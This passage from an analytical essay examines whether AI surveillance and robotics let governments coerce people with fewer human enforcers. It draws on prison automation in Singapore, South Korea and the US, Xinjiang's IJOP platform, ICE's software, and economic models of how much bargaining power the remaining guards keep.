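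Some of these reasons apply only to human guards. Prisoners cannot befriend a delivery robot or gain much by taking it hostage, and software can record every offence without getting tired. But if cameras recorded 400 minor offences a day, the prison would soon run out of privileges to withdraw and cells for solitary confinement, so it would still have to overlook most offences, much as the guards did.

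Custody itself also requires some cooperation from prisoners. They have to get up, wash, take their medicine and walk where they are told, and at Trenton they also did much of the cooking and cleaning. Robots could take over the cooking, but prisoners would still have to agree to eat. In July 2013, men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison in California organised a hunger strike, although the unit existed to keep them apart, and about 30,000 prisoners across the state refused meals at the start. A hunger strike puts pressure on authorities only if they mind prisoners dying.

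Isolation units, which control prisoners without bargaining with them, usually need more staff per prisoner than ordinary prisons. Prisoners there spend 22 or 23 hours a day alone. Officers bring each meal to the cell door, and two or three of them may escort one handcuffed man to the shower. Carrying and escorting make up much of the extra work. If machines could do these tasks, a government could afford to isolate many more people.

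A prison run by machines would also learn less about its prisoners. The New Zealand Department of Corrections warns that technology could weaken the rapport between staff and prisoners, leaving officers fewer chances to notice changes in behaviour. A prisoner who trusts an officer may warn him about a planned stabbing that was never discussed in front of a camera. The department adds that prisoners with almost no human contact may suffer psychological harm.

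### Counting, listening and watching

In August 2025, officers still counted prisoners in person at the John H. Lilley Correctional Center, a minimum-security prison in Oklahoma with 825 prisoners. HPPR's *As Oklahoma prisons embrace AI, critics warn of risks* describes them walking through the dormitories with a list of names on a clipboard, three times during the day and once an hour after lights out. Each count took 15 to 20 minutes. Counting looks easy to automate, and a month earlier Steven Harpe, the head of Oklahoma's prisons, had told a briefing in Congress that facial recognition could do it continuously.

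With eight counts a night, an officer spends 19 to 26 hours a week counting one area. That is more than half of a full-time job, but saving those hours would not necessarily let the prison cut the job. The dormitory may still need an officer in case of a fight, and that officer would have more time between counts. The prison could employ fewer people only if one officer could safely look after two dormitories.

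Bryan Duke, a sergeant at the prison, prefers paper counts. "When you do a paper count, you're physically counting everybody that's here," he told HPPR. An officer who walks past every bunk may also notice that someone is ill, which matters in a prison where a third of the men are elderly or medically frail. Bobby Cleveland, who runs an association for Oklahoma prison staff, asked who would monitor all the new cameras. The state's correctional staffing had fallen by 7.6 per cent in four years, and it had money for nearly 300 more officers than it had managed to hire, so automatic counts there might mainly relieve a staff shortage.

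Singapore was testing automatic prisoner counts by 2018. *Changi Prison has new tech able to detect fights in cells* (Lee, 2018) describes a camera in the cell that compares prisoners' faces with prison records. Officers there usually did three counts a day, each taking up to half an hour.

Software also monitors prisoners' telephone calls. Oklahoma signed a one-year contract for $1.07 million with Leo Technologies, whose Verus system transcribes calls almost immediately and flags words that staff choose, such as "kill" or "snitch". HPPR reports that monitoring software in Alabama flagged the Spanish word for lawyer. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* adds that the telephone company Securus has faced several lawsuits over prisoners' calls to their lawyers. Securus has settled some of them and denies recording protected calls on purpose. Such recordings would be useful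 to a government that wanted to know what prisoners tell their lawyers.

Singapore's prison video software, AVATAR, detects possible fights and self-harm by measuring how often and how intensely prisoners move. It alerts a control room, where an officer checks whether anything is wrong, a prison official explains in Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*. The prison service has also explored software that detects falls and fights in passageways, so that prisoners could walk around without an escort. Video consultations with hospital doctors already replace some trips outside the prison.

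The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that Yancheng, a prison near Beijing, was putting cameras and sensors in every cell. The system was supposed to write a daily report on each prisoner and flag unusual behaviour. Around the same time, Hong Kong's prison service announced its own "smart prison" projects, including wristbands that measure a prisoner's pulse and a robotic arm that searches excrement for swallowed drugs, a job officers otherwise do themselves.

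Old buildings can hold such projects back. The New Zealand Department of Corrections cites research from the United Arab Emirates that found outdated prisons were the biggest obstacle to installing the same technology, even though the country has many smart buildings.

South Korea wants to predict trouble in its prisons as well as detect it. Lee Hong-yeon, the head of its prison service, says in The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026) that AI could combine medical, disciplinary and counselling records to find early signs of violence, self-harm or escape. Officers would then decide whether to offer counselling or treatment, and AI alone would not decide anyone's parole. Eliasar Herrera, a specialist at the US Federal Bureau of Prisons, similarly thinks in Corrections1's *AI behind the walls* that software can flag a fight or a blocked door, but an officer has to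 investigate and decide what to do. As with the CIA's similar promises, keeping officers in charge is a choice, and another government could let the software put people in solitary confinement.

### Robot guards

South Korea tried robots much earlier. *South Korean robot prison guards* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reported that an $864,000 project would send robots with smiling faces to a jail in Pohang for a month-long trial from March 2012. They would patrol the corridors at night, checking cells for injured prisoners or suspicious behaviour, and would not take breaks or accept bribes. But a robot that found trouble would only alert the human guards, who would deal with it (Yirka, 2012, *Robot guards being tested in South Korea*).

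The trial seems to have had no follow-up. *제2차 형의 집행 및 수용자의 처우에 관한 기본계획* (2026), the South Korean Ministry of Justice's prison plan for 2026 to 2030, lists the main technology the ministry has introduced since 2002 and does not mention the robots. The ministry also acknowledges in the plan that it halted or shelved most of its futuristic projects from the previous five years. It attributes delays in adopting AI to high costs and the lack of a specialist department. South Korea's prisons held an average of 63,680 people in 2025 in space meant for 50,614.

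Robots may be more useful on the outer wall, where there is a lot of ground to patrol and few people to deal with. OECD's *AI-Powered Security Robots Successfully Tested on Israeli Prison Walls* (2025) describes a test in Be'er Sheva of rail-mounted robots that can detect and track people. Their response to an intruder was remote-controlled.

Singapore has pursued automation the longest. In 2016 its prisons chief, Soh Wai Wah, told GovInsider about a future "prison without guards" (*Singapore wants a prison without guards*). The phrase was deliberately provocative. He did not plan to cut his staff of 2,500, but wanted them to spend less time on patrol and more on rehabilitation. They would need to read prisoners' body language and gather intelligence by talking to them. In October 2017 the Singapore Prison Service began a pilot at one institution, with cameras throughout and a kiosk where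 prisoners could buy canteen goods themselves.

Nine years later, Singapore's officers still break up fights. *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (Mujibah, 2026) describes a robot that may help them. It weighs 510 kilograms, stands 1.57 metres tall and can shoot pepper spray up to 5 metres. The prison service planned to test one in each of three prisons for three months from October 2026. When a fight begins, the robot is meant to order the prisoners to stop, then spend about 20 seconds spraying those who refuse, until officers arrive. It cannot yet detect a fight and respond by itself. At a demonstration in September, an operator drove it by remote control through a plastic chair towards two officers pretending to fight, and sprayed them with water.

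Prison assaults in Singapore rose from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025. The prison service attributes the increase partly to having more young inmates and more prisoners on remand. Their numbers grew by 36 and 21 per cent respectively, according to Yusof (2026), *Prison assaults up, with rise in young inmates, remand prisoners*. Better cameras may also detect assaults that officers used to miss, so the increase doesn't show that the cameras failed. Nobody escaped that year, according to the Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025*.

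Other plans cover more of a guard's routine. Delinia Lewis, an associate warden in California who is starting a company to make prison robots, told The Marshall Project that the robots could hand out medicine, feed prisoners in their cells and search for drugs. She hopes this will happen within ten years. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* (2026) lists cell searches among the uses of Singapore's planned humanoids. Searching an empty cell is much easier than searching a prisoner, who may resist.

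A prison is in some ways easier for robots than a street or a private house. The government can build it with level floors, wide doors and a hatch in every cell, and the prisoners cannot leave. If each cell had its own shower and a small yard behind it, prisoners would not need many of the trips on which guards now escort them. A cart could deliver meals through the hatch, and the control room could open the doors remotely. Most of this needs little new technology, so a government that did not care what isolation does to people could already run a prison with far fewer guards.

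Some emergencies would still need someone nearby. A wristband can alert staff when a prisoner's pulse stops, but if he has hanged himself, someone has to cut him down within minutes. If a prisoner covers his camera with wet paper and refuses to come to the door, officers have to go in, because no robot can yet restrain him. Equipment also breaks, as it did in June 2013, when all the cell doors in a high-security wing of a Miami jail opened at once. Several prisoners went after another man, who jumped from an upper floor to get away.

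### Electronic tags and home confinement

A government can avoid much of this work by confining people at home. A judge in New Mexico first tried an electronic tag on an offender in 1983. The simplest tags send a radio signal from the wearer's ankle to a box in the house, which reports when the person goes out of range. Others use satellite positioning to track the wearer outside the home too. The wearer pays for food, heating and rent, and usually has to charge the tag.

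Monitoring people with electronic tags takes very few staff. Suppose 1,000 people wear tags and together set off 20 alerts a day, mostly because of flat batteries and late buses. One person at a monitoring desk could phone everyone who sets off an alert, and covering that desk around the clock takes about five employees. If two alerts a day each require a three-hour visit by two officers, the visits take another two or three full-time employees. The total is seven or eight, compared with 173 in the illustrative prison of the same size. Real programmes need more people, for example to fit the tags and help wearers find work.

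When someone cuts off a tag and disappears, officers still have to find and arrest them, and a court then usually needs a cell to send them to. Most wearers stay at home partly to avoid that cell. Tags therefore let a small prison support the confinement of many more people, but they would work less well without a prison.

Some supervision in the community is also becoming automatic. About one in four Singapore inmates serve the last part of their sentence outside prison, according to Justice Trends. The prison service has been testing unstaffed cubicles where people with drug convictions can give urine samples at any hour.

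A tag shows where the bookkeeper is, but he could still collect union money at his kitchen table. To stop that, the police would also have to monitor his phone and his visitors. When Chinese officials confined Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist, to his farmhouse in Shandong after his release from prison in 2010, dozens of guards surrounded the house and turned away journalists and supporters. In April 2012 he climbed over a wall at night, broke his foot and escaped, and the guards took several days to notice. A working tag could have alerted them within minutes, but it could not have kept his visitors out.

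## Have security forces that adopted AI needed fewer people?

A police force that can find suspects in a tenth of the time could dismiss most of its investigators or look for ten times as many suspects. Police in Chinese cities that bought facial recognition in the 2010s seem to have hired slightly fewer people afterwards. But in the Chinese region of Xinjiang and in American immigration enforcement, governments recruited thousands of officers while buying software to find people.

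### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 were between public security agencies, mostly police, and companies that make facial-recognition software. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched the contracts and the unrest by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the surrounding countryside.

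Prefectures bought more facial recognition software and cameras in the three months after unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because the places with the most software also tend to have the most unrest.

The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When there is unrest in several parts of China on the same day, local weather affects whether people in a particular city join in. They took 18 daily weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Because the police cannot control the weather, the researchers could then test whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more software.

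They did. The result can be written as a simple formula:

effect of unrest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*

Here *S* is the amount of software the police had already bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, *S* is 0 and the effect is 0.92. With one standard deviation more, the effect is 0.69, a quarter less. One standard deviation more of software and high-resolution cameras combined cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

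Software bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying modern technology. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction from software alone could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Police chiefs who bought a lot of software may also have cracked down in ways the data do not show, though accounting for past police hiring hardly changed the result.

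The study also found that a year after police departments bought the software, they hired fewer people and a larger share of the recruits were desk officers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software replaces some patrol officers but still needs desk officers to analyse its output. The changes were small. An increase of one standard deviation in software contracts was associated with about six fewer recruits a year, in prefectures that hired 59 on average, and with a rise of four or five percentage points in the share of desk jobs. The fall in hiring could be due to chance.

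Even if the fall in hiring is real, the software may not have caused it. The researchers did not use the weather to isolate the effect on hiring, so they found only an association. A department that has just paid for software may have less money for salaries, or it may have recruited heavily right after the unrest and needed fewer people the next year. The software may also have prevented protests, leaving the police with fewer crowds to control without making any officer's work quicker.

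A force can hire fewer people and still grow. For example, a force of 2,000 that loses 60 officers a year still grows by 10 if it cuts its annual recruitment from 76 to 70. Job listings may also miss many of the assistants whom Chinese police forces employ on contract.

The technology in the study is now old. Newer camera systems can search for behaviour as well as faces. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, local authorities began adding them after violent attacks led to a government directive in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of how these systems affected police numbers.

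Recent figures from London suggest that facial recognition still makes only a minority of suspect identifications. New Statesman (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects between April 2024 and March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, or about a fifth. The figures come from Mick Neville, who founded the force's unit of officers with an exceptional memory for faces and thinks AI has held the unit back. He therefore has an interest in the comparison, and the figures do not include the hours each method took.

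### How Xinjiang's police platform chose people

Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, has about 23 million residents, including some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Deadly riots broke out in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and Uyghur militants later carried out a series of attacks. In late 2016 the government began detaining Muslims in large numbers. Estimates put the number held in camps at up to a million. The government said the camps were vocational training centres.

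The police chose many of these people with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, identity cards, petrol stations and electricity meters. It might flag someone for using a phone registered to another person, leaving their registered area without permission, or using more electricity than normal. The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021) adds that an unexpected visitor or a call from abroad could be enough.

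It is unclear how much AI the platform used. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* draws on a security company's analysis of the phone app that officers used with it. Much of the system seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. But Human Rights Watch could not see the central system, which may have been more sophisticated than the app. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about IJOP, described it to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, as a system that substituted AI for human judgement.

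In either case, flagging someone created work for people. The platform sent the case to an officer's phone. The officer visited the person or their relatives, asked where the person had been and whom they knew, and often searched their phone for banned apps. The officer then typed in the answers and details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car, and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious. EFF, an American digital rights group, concluded that the system needed "a massive amount of manual labor".

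The police had a lot of help. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit residents and report on them. Under a related campaign that began in October 2016, officials regularly stayed in Muslim families' homes. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes how neighbourhood committee officials visited the family of Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old in Urumqi, six times in one week and wrote reports on what the family was doing. Abliz was in a camp at the time, after the authorities had caught him using a file-sharing app.

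One official quoted by Human Rights Watch said the eyes of colleagues trying to keep up with the platform were "so tired and reddened". Supervisors used the same app to score how well officials completed their tasks, and those who fell behind risked being accused of disloyalty.

### A week of flagged names

One of the documents that ICIJ obtained covers about a week in June 2017, when IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials also put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as temporarily out of reach. Some people on the list had died, and other people were using their identity cards. The Chinese government calls the documents fabricated, but specialists who examined them for ICIJ considered them authentic.

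If officials had dealt with everyone except the 5,508, they detained about 87 per cent of the people they reached, so they evidently rejected few of the platform's suggestions. A leaked list from Aksu, another part of Xinjiang, shows the same sequence. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that IJOP had apparently flagged more than 2,000 people, whom officials then evaluated and sent to camps.

Even a cursory check of four hours per case would take 97,648 hours for 24,412 cases, which is a week's work for about 2,800 people. That doesn't count the officers who had to make the arrests and guard the camps.

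### Recruitment in Xinjiang

Police recruitment in Xinjiang grew rapidly as this surveillance spread. The authorities advertised 100,680 security jobs in the twelve months after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years. Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, estimates that by 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 residents, more than twice the Chinese average of 212. East Germany had about 453 regular police per 100,000 in 1989, not counting the Stasi.

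These figures are rough because Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force. Zenz assumed that the authorities filled three-quarters of the jobs they advertised and lost 3 per cent of their officers each year. Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo* reports that the authorities filled about 70 per cent of the posts in a sample of recruitment drives for assistant police. At that rate, the 100,680 advertisements would have produced about 70,000 recruits. Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) notes that the estimates also omit the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force, and the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms and towns in the region.

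Most of the new jobs were for assistant police, who needed less education than regular officers. They patrolled, checked identity cards and phones at checkpoints, and staffed some 7,500 small police stations. Central Urumqi and Kashgar had a station every 300 to 500 metres. Each station had six to thirty staff and was responsible for watching its part of the neighbourhood.

Cameras reduced the labour needed to watch a street. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and about 1,000 staff to monitor them. Because the staff covered all hours of the day, only about 200 could have been on duty at once, with nearly 800 cameras each. But an estimated 86,000 people took part in what officials called grid management, which divided the city into 6,281 small areas with their own patrols. Cameras could help direct these patrols, but people still had to do physical tasks such as searching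 phones.

The software may not have caused the recruitment. The government had decided to control Xinjiang much more closely, and it bought technology and hired people for that purpose. It also had an economic reason to hire, because jobs were scarce in the region and police work gave a salary to Uyghurs whom the government might otherwise have considered a threat. No other region ran the same campaign without the software, so the software's effect on staffing is hard to separate from the campaign's.

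### American immigration enforcement

The United States is a recent case that involves newer software. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people who are in the country illegally. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration began a campaign of mass deportation.

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, the company behind most of the Maven targeting system, a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software meant to help ICE choose whom to pursue and follow each case until the person leaves the country. Another Palantir tool shows possible targets on a map and estimates how likely each address is to be current. Officers on the street can photograph a stranger with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches government databases for a matching face.

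These tools do work that once took an officer hours of searching through separate records, yet ICE hired faster than ever. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said that the agency had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents in less than a year. That September the administration planned to hire 5,000 more, as part of an expansion of 10,000 by 2029 (Figueroa Hernandez, *Trump administration to hire 5,000 more Immigration and Enforcement agents*, 2026). The department's own watchdog later found that the department had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly, according to AP's *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training* (2026).

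The money also went mostly to people and buildings. Congress gave ICE about $30 billion to expand, roughly a thousand times the value of the ImmigrationOS contract, and another $45 billion for detention. ICE held about 39,000 people when Trump took office and around 70,000 a year later, and it was planning for more than 100,000 beds.

CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* gives government figures of more than 491,000 immigration arrests and 483,000 deportations in the 2026 financial year. In the 2024 financial year, ICE's deportation branch made about 113,000 arrests. If the two counts are comparable, arrests rose more than fourfold while the number of officers roughly doubled:

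| Financial year | Arrests | Officers and agents | Arrests per officer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 113,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 2026 | 491,000 | 22,000 | 22 |

Software that halved the labour needed for an arrest could produce this result, but so could other changes. Other federal agencies lent ICE thousands of staff, who do not appear in the table. More local police forces agreed to help ICE, and collecting someone from a county jail takes much less time than finding them at home. Officers also arrested many people they had not been looking for, which takes no investigation. The government has not published how many hours its officers spend on each kind of arrest, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from software.

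Even in 2026, ICE's officers and agents averaged only 22 arrests a year each, or about one every two and a half weeks. Some agents investigate smuggling and other crimes, and officers also have to transport detainees, prepare their cases and put them on planes. Software can find an address in seconds, but people still have to do most of that other work.

### Hours per case and number of cases

AI can save labour on each case even as the number of enforcers rises. The number of employees needed is *h* × *Q* / *T*, where *h* is the hours of work each case takes, *Q* is the number of cases a year and *T* is the hours one employee works in a year. The workforce shrinks only if *h* falls by a larger factor than *Q* rises. If the number of cases doubles, for example, the hours per case have to fall by more than half.

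In the following illustration, each employee works 1,600 hours a year, and software cuts the time needed to find a person from ten hours to one. The time needed to arrest and hold the person stays the same.

| | Hours to find | Hours to arrest | Hours to hold | Cases a year | Employees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without software | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |
| With software | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 69 |
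| With software and more cases | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 139 |

The software does nine-tenths of the finding, but saves only 7.5 per cent of the total labour because finding was a small part of the work. Doubling the number of cases then nearly doubles the workforce. Nearly all the extra employees are guards, whose work does not involve the software.

In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because efficient engines were worth using in more places. Cheap surveillance could likewise lead a government to pursue people it would once have left alone. Xinjiang may be an example. Without automatic records of phones and electricity use, officials there would have struggled to pick people out solely because their electricity bills were unusual.

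But a government can also decide to coerce more people first and buy the software afterwards, which seems closer to what happened in the United States. Trump had promised mass deportations before ICE bought ImmigrationOS, and Congress was willing to spend so much that saving on investigators' wages could hardly have mattered. Maven more clearly saved labour on one task, but the American military also used it to strike far more targets in a day.

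Software also may not always save labour per case. Officials had to check the people IJOP flagged and supply much of the data it used to flag them. If the police had relied on a few informers instead, they might have investigated fewer people and spent less time on each. Human Rights Watch expected the authorities to automate some of this data collection. For example, a language model could now read the contents of a confiscated phone in minutes, though someone would still have to confiscate the phone.

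The fairest test would be a force that adopted AI while its aims stayed the same. The Chinese prefectures come closest, since most of them were not carrying out a campaign like Xinjiang's, and hiring there fell only slightly. Newer software could have a larger effect, but it won't be visible in the total headcount of forces that are expanding for other reasons.

Security forces may also need fewer officers on the streets once they have detained most of the people they were looking for. By 2021 many of Xinjiang's checkpoints and police stations had gone, according to Taipei Times (2021). A traveller quoted in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp* (2024) returned in 2023 and no longer saw the checkpoints between cities or the face scanners in parks and markets, although police in Yarkant still registered people arriving by train. Better software may have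 made some checkpoints unnecessary, but residents also had years of reasons to be afraid, which may have reduced the need for checkpoints too.

Many of the enforcers may have moved to guarding detainees. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) reports an estimate that more than 500,000 members of Turkic minorities were still in prison or internment. Guarding them would take about 86,500 people at the staffing level of the illustrative prison, which has 173 officers for every 1,000 prisoners.

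## If people still do one task, how much power does that give them?

A ruler who automates most tasks in the chain needs far fewer enforcers. But each remaining enforcer may be able to do more damage by refusing to work, so a small workforce is not necessarily weak.

### How many people are left

Suppose *N* people enforce a ruler's orders. If a task employs a share *s* of them and machines take over a fraction *a* of its work, the task still needs *N* × *s* × (1 − *a*) people. Adding up all the tasks gives the total:

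people still needed = *N* × sum of *s*(1 − *a*)

The table applies this to an invented force of 100,000.

| Task | At the start | Software does everything except arrests and prisons | Robots also do 90 per cent of arrests and prison work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interpreting intelligence | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Local knowledge | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Target judgement | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrests | 35,000 | 35,000 | 3,500 |
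| Prisons | 30,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 65,000 | 6,500 |

Even with perfect software, the ruler would still need nearly two-thirds of the payroll. The largest cut would come from robots that can arrest and guard people, which nobody has yet built. Automating target judgement would cut only 5,000 jobs, but those are the people who can decide to leave someone alone.

The formula assumes that the amount of coercion stays the same. If the ruler arrested and imprisoned five times as many people, the 6,500 would become 32,500. The formula also assumes that a tenth of the work needs a tenth of the staff, but a prison that needs someone on call at night has to employ at least one officer, however little work there is.

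### Why the last task becomes more valuable

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed its joints. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work that can fail in this way. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the product depends on all the qualities multiplied together. Extra workers cannot make up for bad ones, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef.

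If each of the five tasks of coercion succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the government ends up holding about 77 per cent (0.95⁵) of the people it wants to hold. If all the guards stop working, that share falls to zero, however good the government's software is.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that when machines take over some of the tasks in such a chain, the tasks left to people can become more valuable, and workers can earn more. In the example, if machines that never failed did everything except guard prisoners, the government would hold 95 per cent of the people it wanted. If the guards let half their prisoners escape, the government would lose nearly 48 prisoners for every 100 people it wanted, compared with 39 before automation.

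These economists were studying wages rather than strikes, but workers whose work is worth more can usually do more harm by withholding it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly points out that sabotaging one link can do a lot of damage when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Kremer also argues that when work is done in stages, the most reliable workers should do the last ones, because a late mistake wastes everything done before it. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, leaving the face and hands to him. Guards do the last stage of coercion, so a guard who lets a prisoner out wastes the work of the analysts who identified him and the officers who caught him.

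Coercion is probably less fragile than a space shuttle, because a government can make up for some weaknesses. Better intelligence, for example, lets a small number of arrest teams go after the people who matter most. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow for this with a number, σ (sigma), that measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives their formula for what happens when machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stays the same:

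new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of total costs that went on the automated tasks before they were automated. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at one-half, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. In the invented force, interpretation, local knowledge and target judgement account for 35 per cent of the staff. Nobody has measured σ for coercion, but if everyone earns the same, automating all three tasks without limit would let the existing arrest teams and guards achieve 54 per cent more when σ is one-half, and only 11 per cent more when σ is one-fifth.

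A ruler might leave several of these tasks to people for years and then automate them together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. If software chooses a suspect and a robot can make the arrest, an official who has to approve each case in between slows down both.

### Would the ruler miss them?

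Autor gauges workers' importance by asking whether anyone would miss them if they all stayed at home today. People would miss them as long as their work is a bottleneck, meaning that nothing else can replace it. Once machines can do every task, replacing a missing worker takes only the computing power needed to do the same work.

People can still do a task without having any power over the ruler. If a prison has robots in storage that could do the guards' work, it may employ guards only because they cost less than running the robots. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) includes policing and national security among the likely bottlenecks in an economy. In his model, the economy eventually automates all of them, but he assumes that AI can do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing.

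Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, argue that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations even when firms do not carry it out. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) find that, other things being equal, firms tend to automate tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Guards who win a large pay rise by threatening to strike therefore give their employer more reason to replace them with robots.

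### A small group is easier to control

A ruler who needs 6,500 enforcers instead of 100,000 can keep only the most loyal 6.5%. If the 100,000 earned $20,000 each, the ruler could pay the 6,500 more than $300,000 each from the same $2 billion. Software could read all their messages and would produce few enough alerts to check quickly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces limit a government. They can refuse orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let others overthrow it, if it harms the part of the population they come from. The second limit is weaker when the force is small, because the ruler can recruit all of it from one clan or from abroad.

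But a small, well-paid force can be dangerous to its employer. Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected the emperor, had only several thousand men. In AD 193 some of them killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to impose discipline, and the Guard then sold the throne to the highest bidder. High pay did not make the guards loyal, because a new emperor could offer more.

How easily a few people can stop an order depends on whether it needs all of them. Suppose five operators work in a control room, and each decides independently, with a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order. If the order needs all five, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will refuse and stop it. If any one of them can carry it out, it is stopped only if all five refuse, which would happen about once in three million orders. In Kremer's model every task is essential, but a worker is essential only if nobody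 else can do the same task.

In practice the five would talk to each other, and might refuse together far more often than that. Five people in a room can agree much more easily than 30,000 guards spread across a country. Remote operation would let the ruler put them in separate buildings, but the ruler would then need other people or software to coordinate their work.

### Replacing strikers in New York

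In February 2025 thousands of prison officers in New York State began an illegal strike over violence, compulsory overtime and a law limiting solitary confinement. *Four Months After Guard Strike, Prison Staffing Crisis Persists* (Gelardi, 2025) reports that officials locked prisoners in their cells for days at a time. Governor Kathy Hochul called in the National Guard, whose members are mostly part-time soldiers. *Friend Blasts $1B Prison Guard Deployment Spending* (New York State Assembly), a statement by a lawmaker who opposes the deployment, puts its peak at nearly 7,000 Guard members. The prisons had employed about 13,500 officers and sergeants before the strike.

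The replacements needed little training for the simplest work. *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that more than 3,100 of them took a one-week course. They counted prisoners, delivered meals and watched people in solitary confinement. Helicopters flew some of them from a baseball field in the Bronx to a prison 250 miles away, and many slept on cots in prison gyms.

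The strike ended after about three weeks. The state had temporarily suspended parts of the solitary confinement law and offered extra pay, and it fired around 2,000 officers who stayed out. The officers won some concessions but did not force the state to release its prisoners. Prisoners suffered much of the harm. Legal Aid Society's *I'm Just Collateral Damage* (2025) cites a New York Times report that seven died during the strike, though some might have died anyway.

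Replacing the strikers was expensive. WRVO's *New York prison strike has $1 billion tab* (2026) reports that the state expected to spend $700 million on the deployment by the end of March 2026, and Hochul proposed another $535 million. A soldier in the prisons received at least $3,671 every two weeks, while a new prison officer earned about $2,550 before overtime. The state also lowered the minimum age for officers from 21 to 18. Even so, WAMC's *NY prisons still staffed by National Guard amid ongoing vacancies* (2026) counted only 10,956 officers and sergeants a year after the strike, with 4,600 posts vacant.

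About 2,600 soldiers were still staffing the prisons in August 2026. Corrections1's *N.Y. Guard members receive $2K bonuses every 2 weeks while staffing prisons* reports one lawmaker's estimate that they cost $50 million a month, or about $19,000 per soldier. A government with less money or no soldiers to spare would have found the strike much harder to survive.

A ruler who had automated the army as well as the police might have no soldiers to send, but the 93,500 enforcers who had lost their jobs would include plenty of trained guards. How easily strikers could be replaced also depends on what work remains. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. Almost anyone could replace a striker if robots handled the fights and people only carried trays, but replacements would be scarce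 if people did only the work that was too difficult for robots.

### Avoiding the task

New York would also need fewer officers if it held fewer people. State senator Julia Salazar wants to close more prisons and make it easier for older prisoners to get parole, according to WRVO. A ruler who wants to keep people under control can avoid a task in other ways. Electronic tags replace some prison cells, and British aircraft in Iraq bombed people until they surrendered, so no one had to go in and arrest them. If the invented government stopped imprisoning four-fifths of its prisoners, it could cut its prison staff from 30,000 to about 6,000 without using robots.

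One way to do this is to expel people. In February 2023 Nicaragua's government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to Washington and stripped them of their nationality. It no longer had to guard them, but they could now campaign against it from abroad. Expulsion also depends on another country accepting the prisoners, and the ruler loses their skills and taxes. Bishop Rolando Álvarez refused to board the plane, and a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison the next day, so the government still needed guards to hold him.

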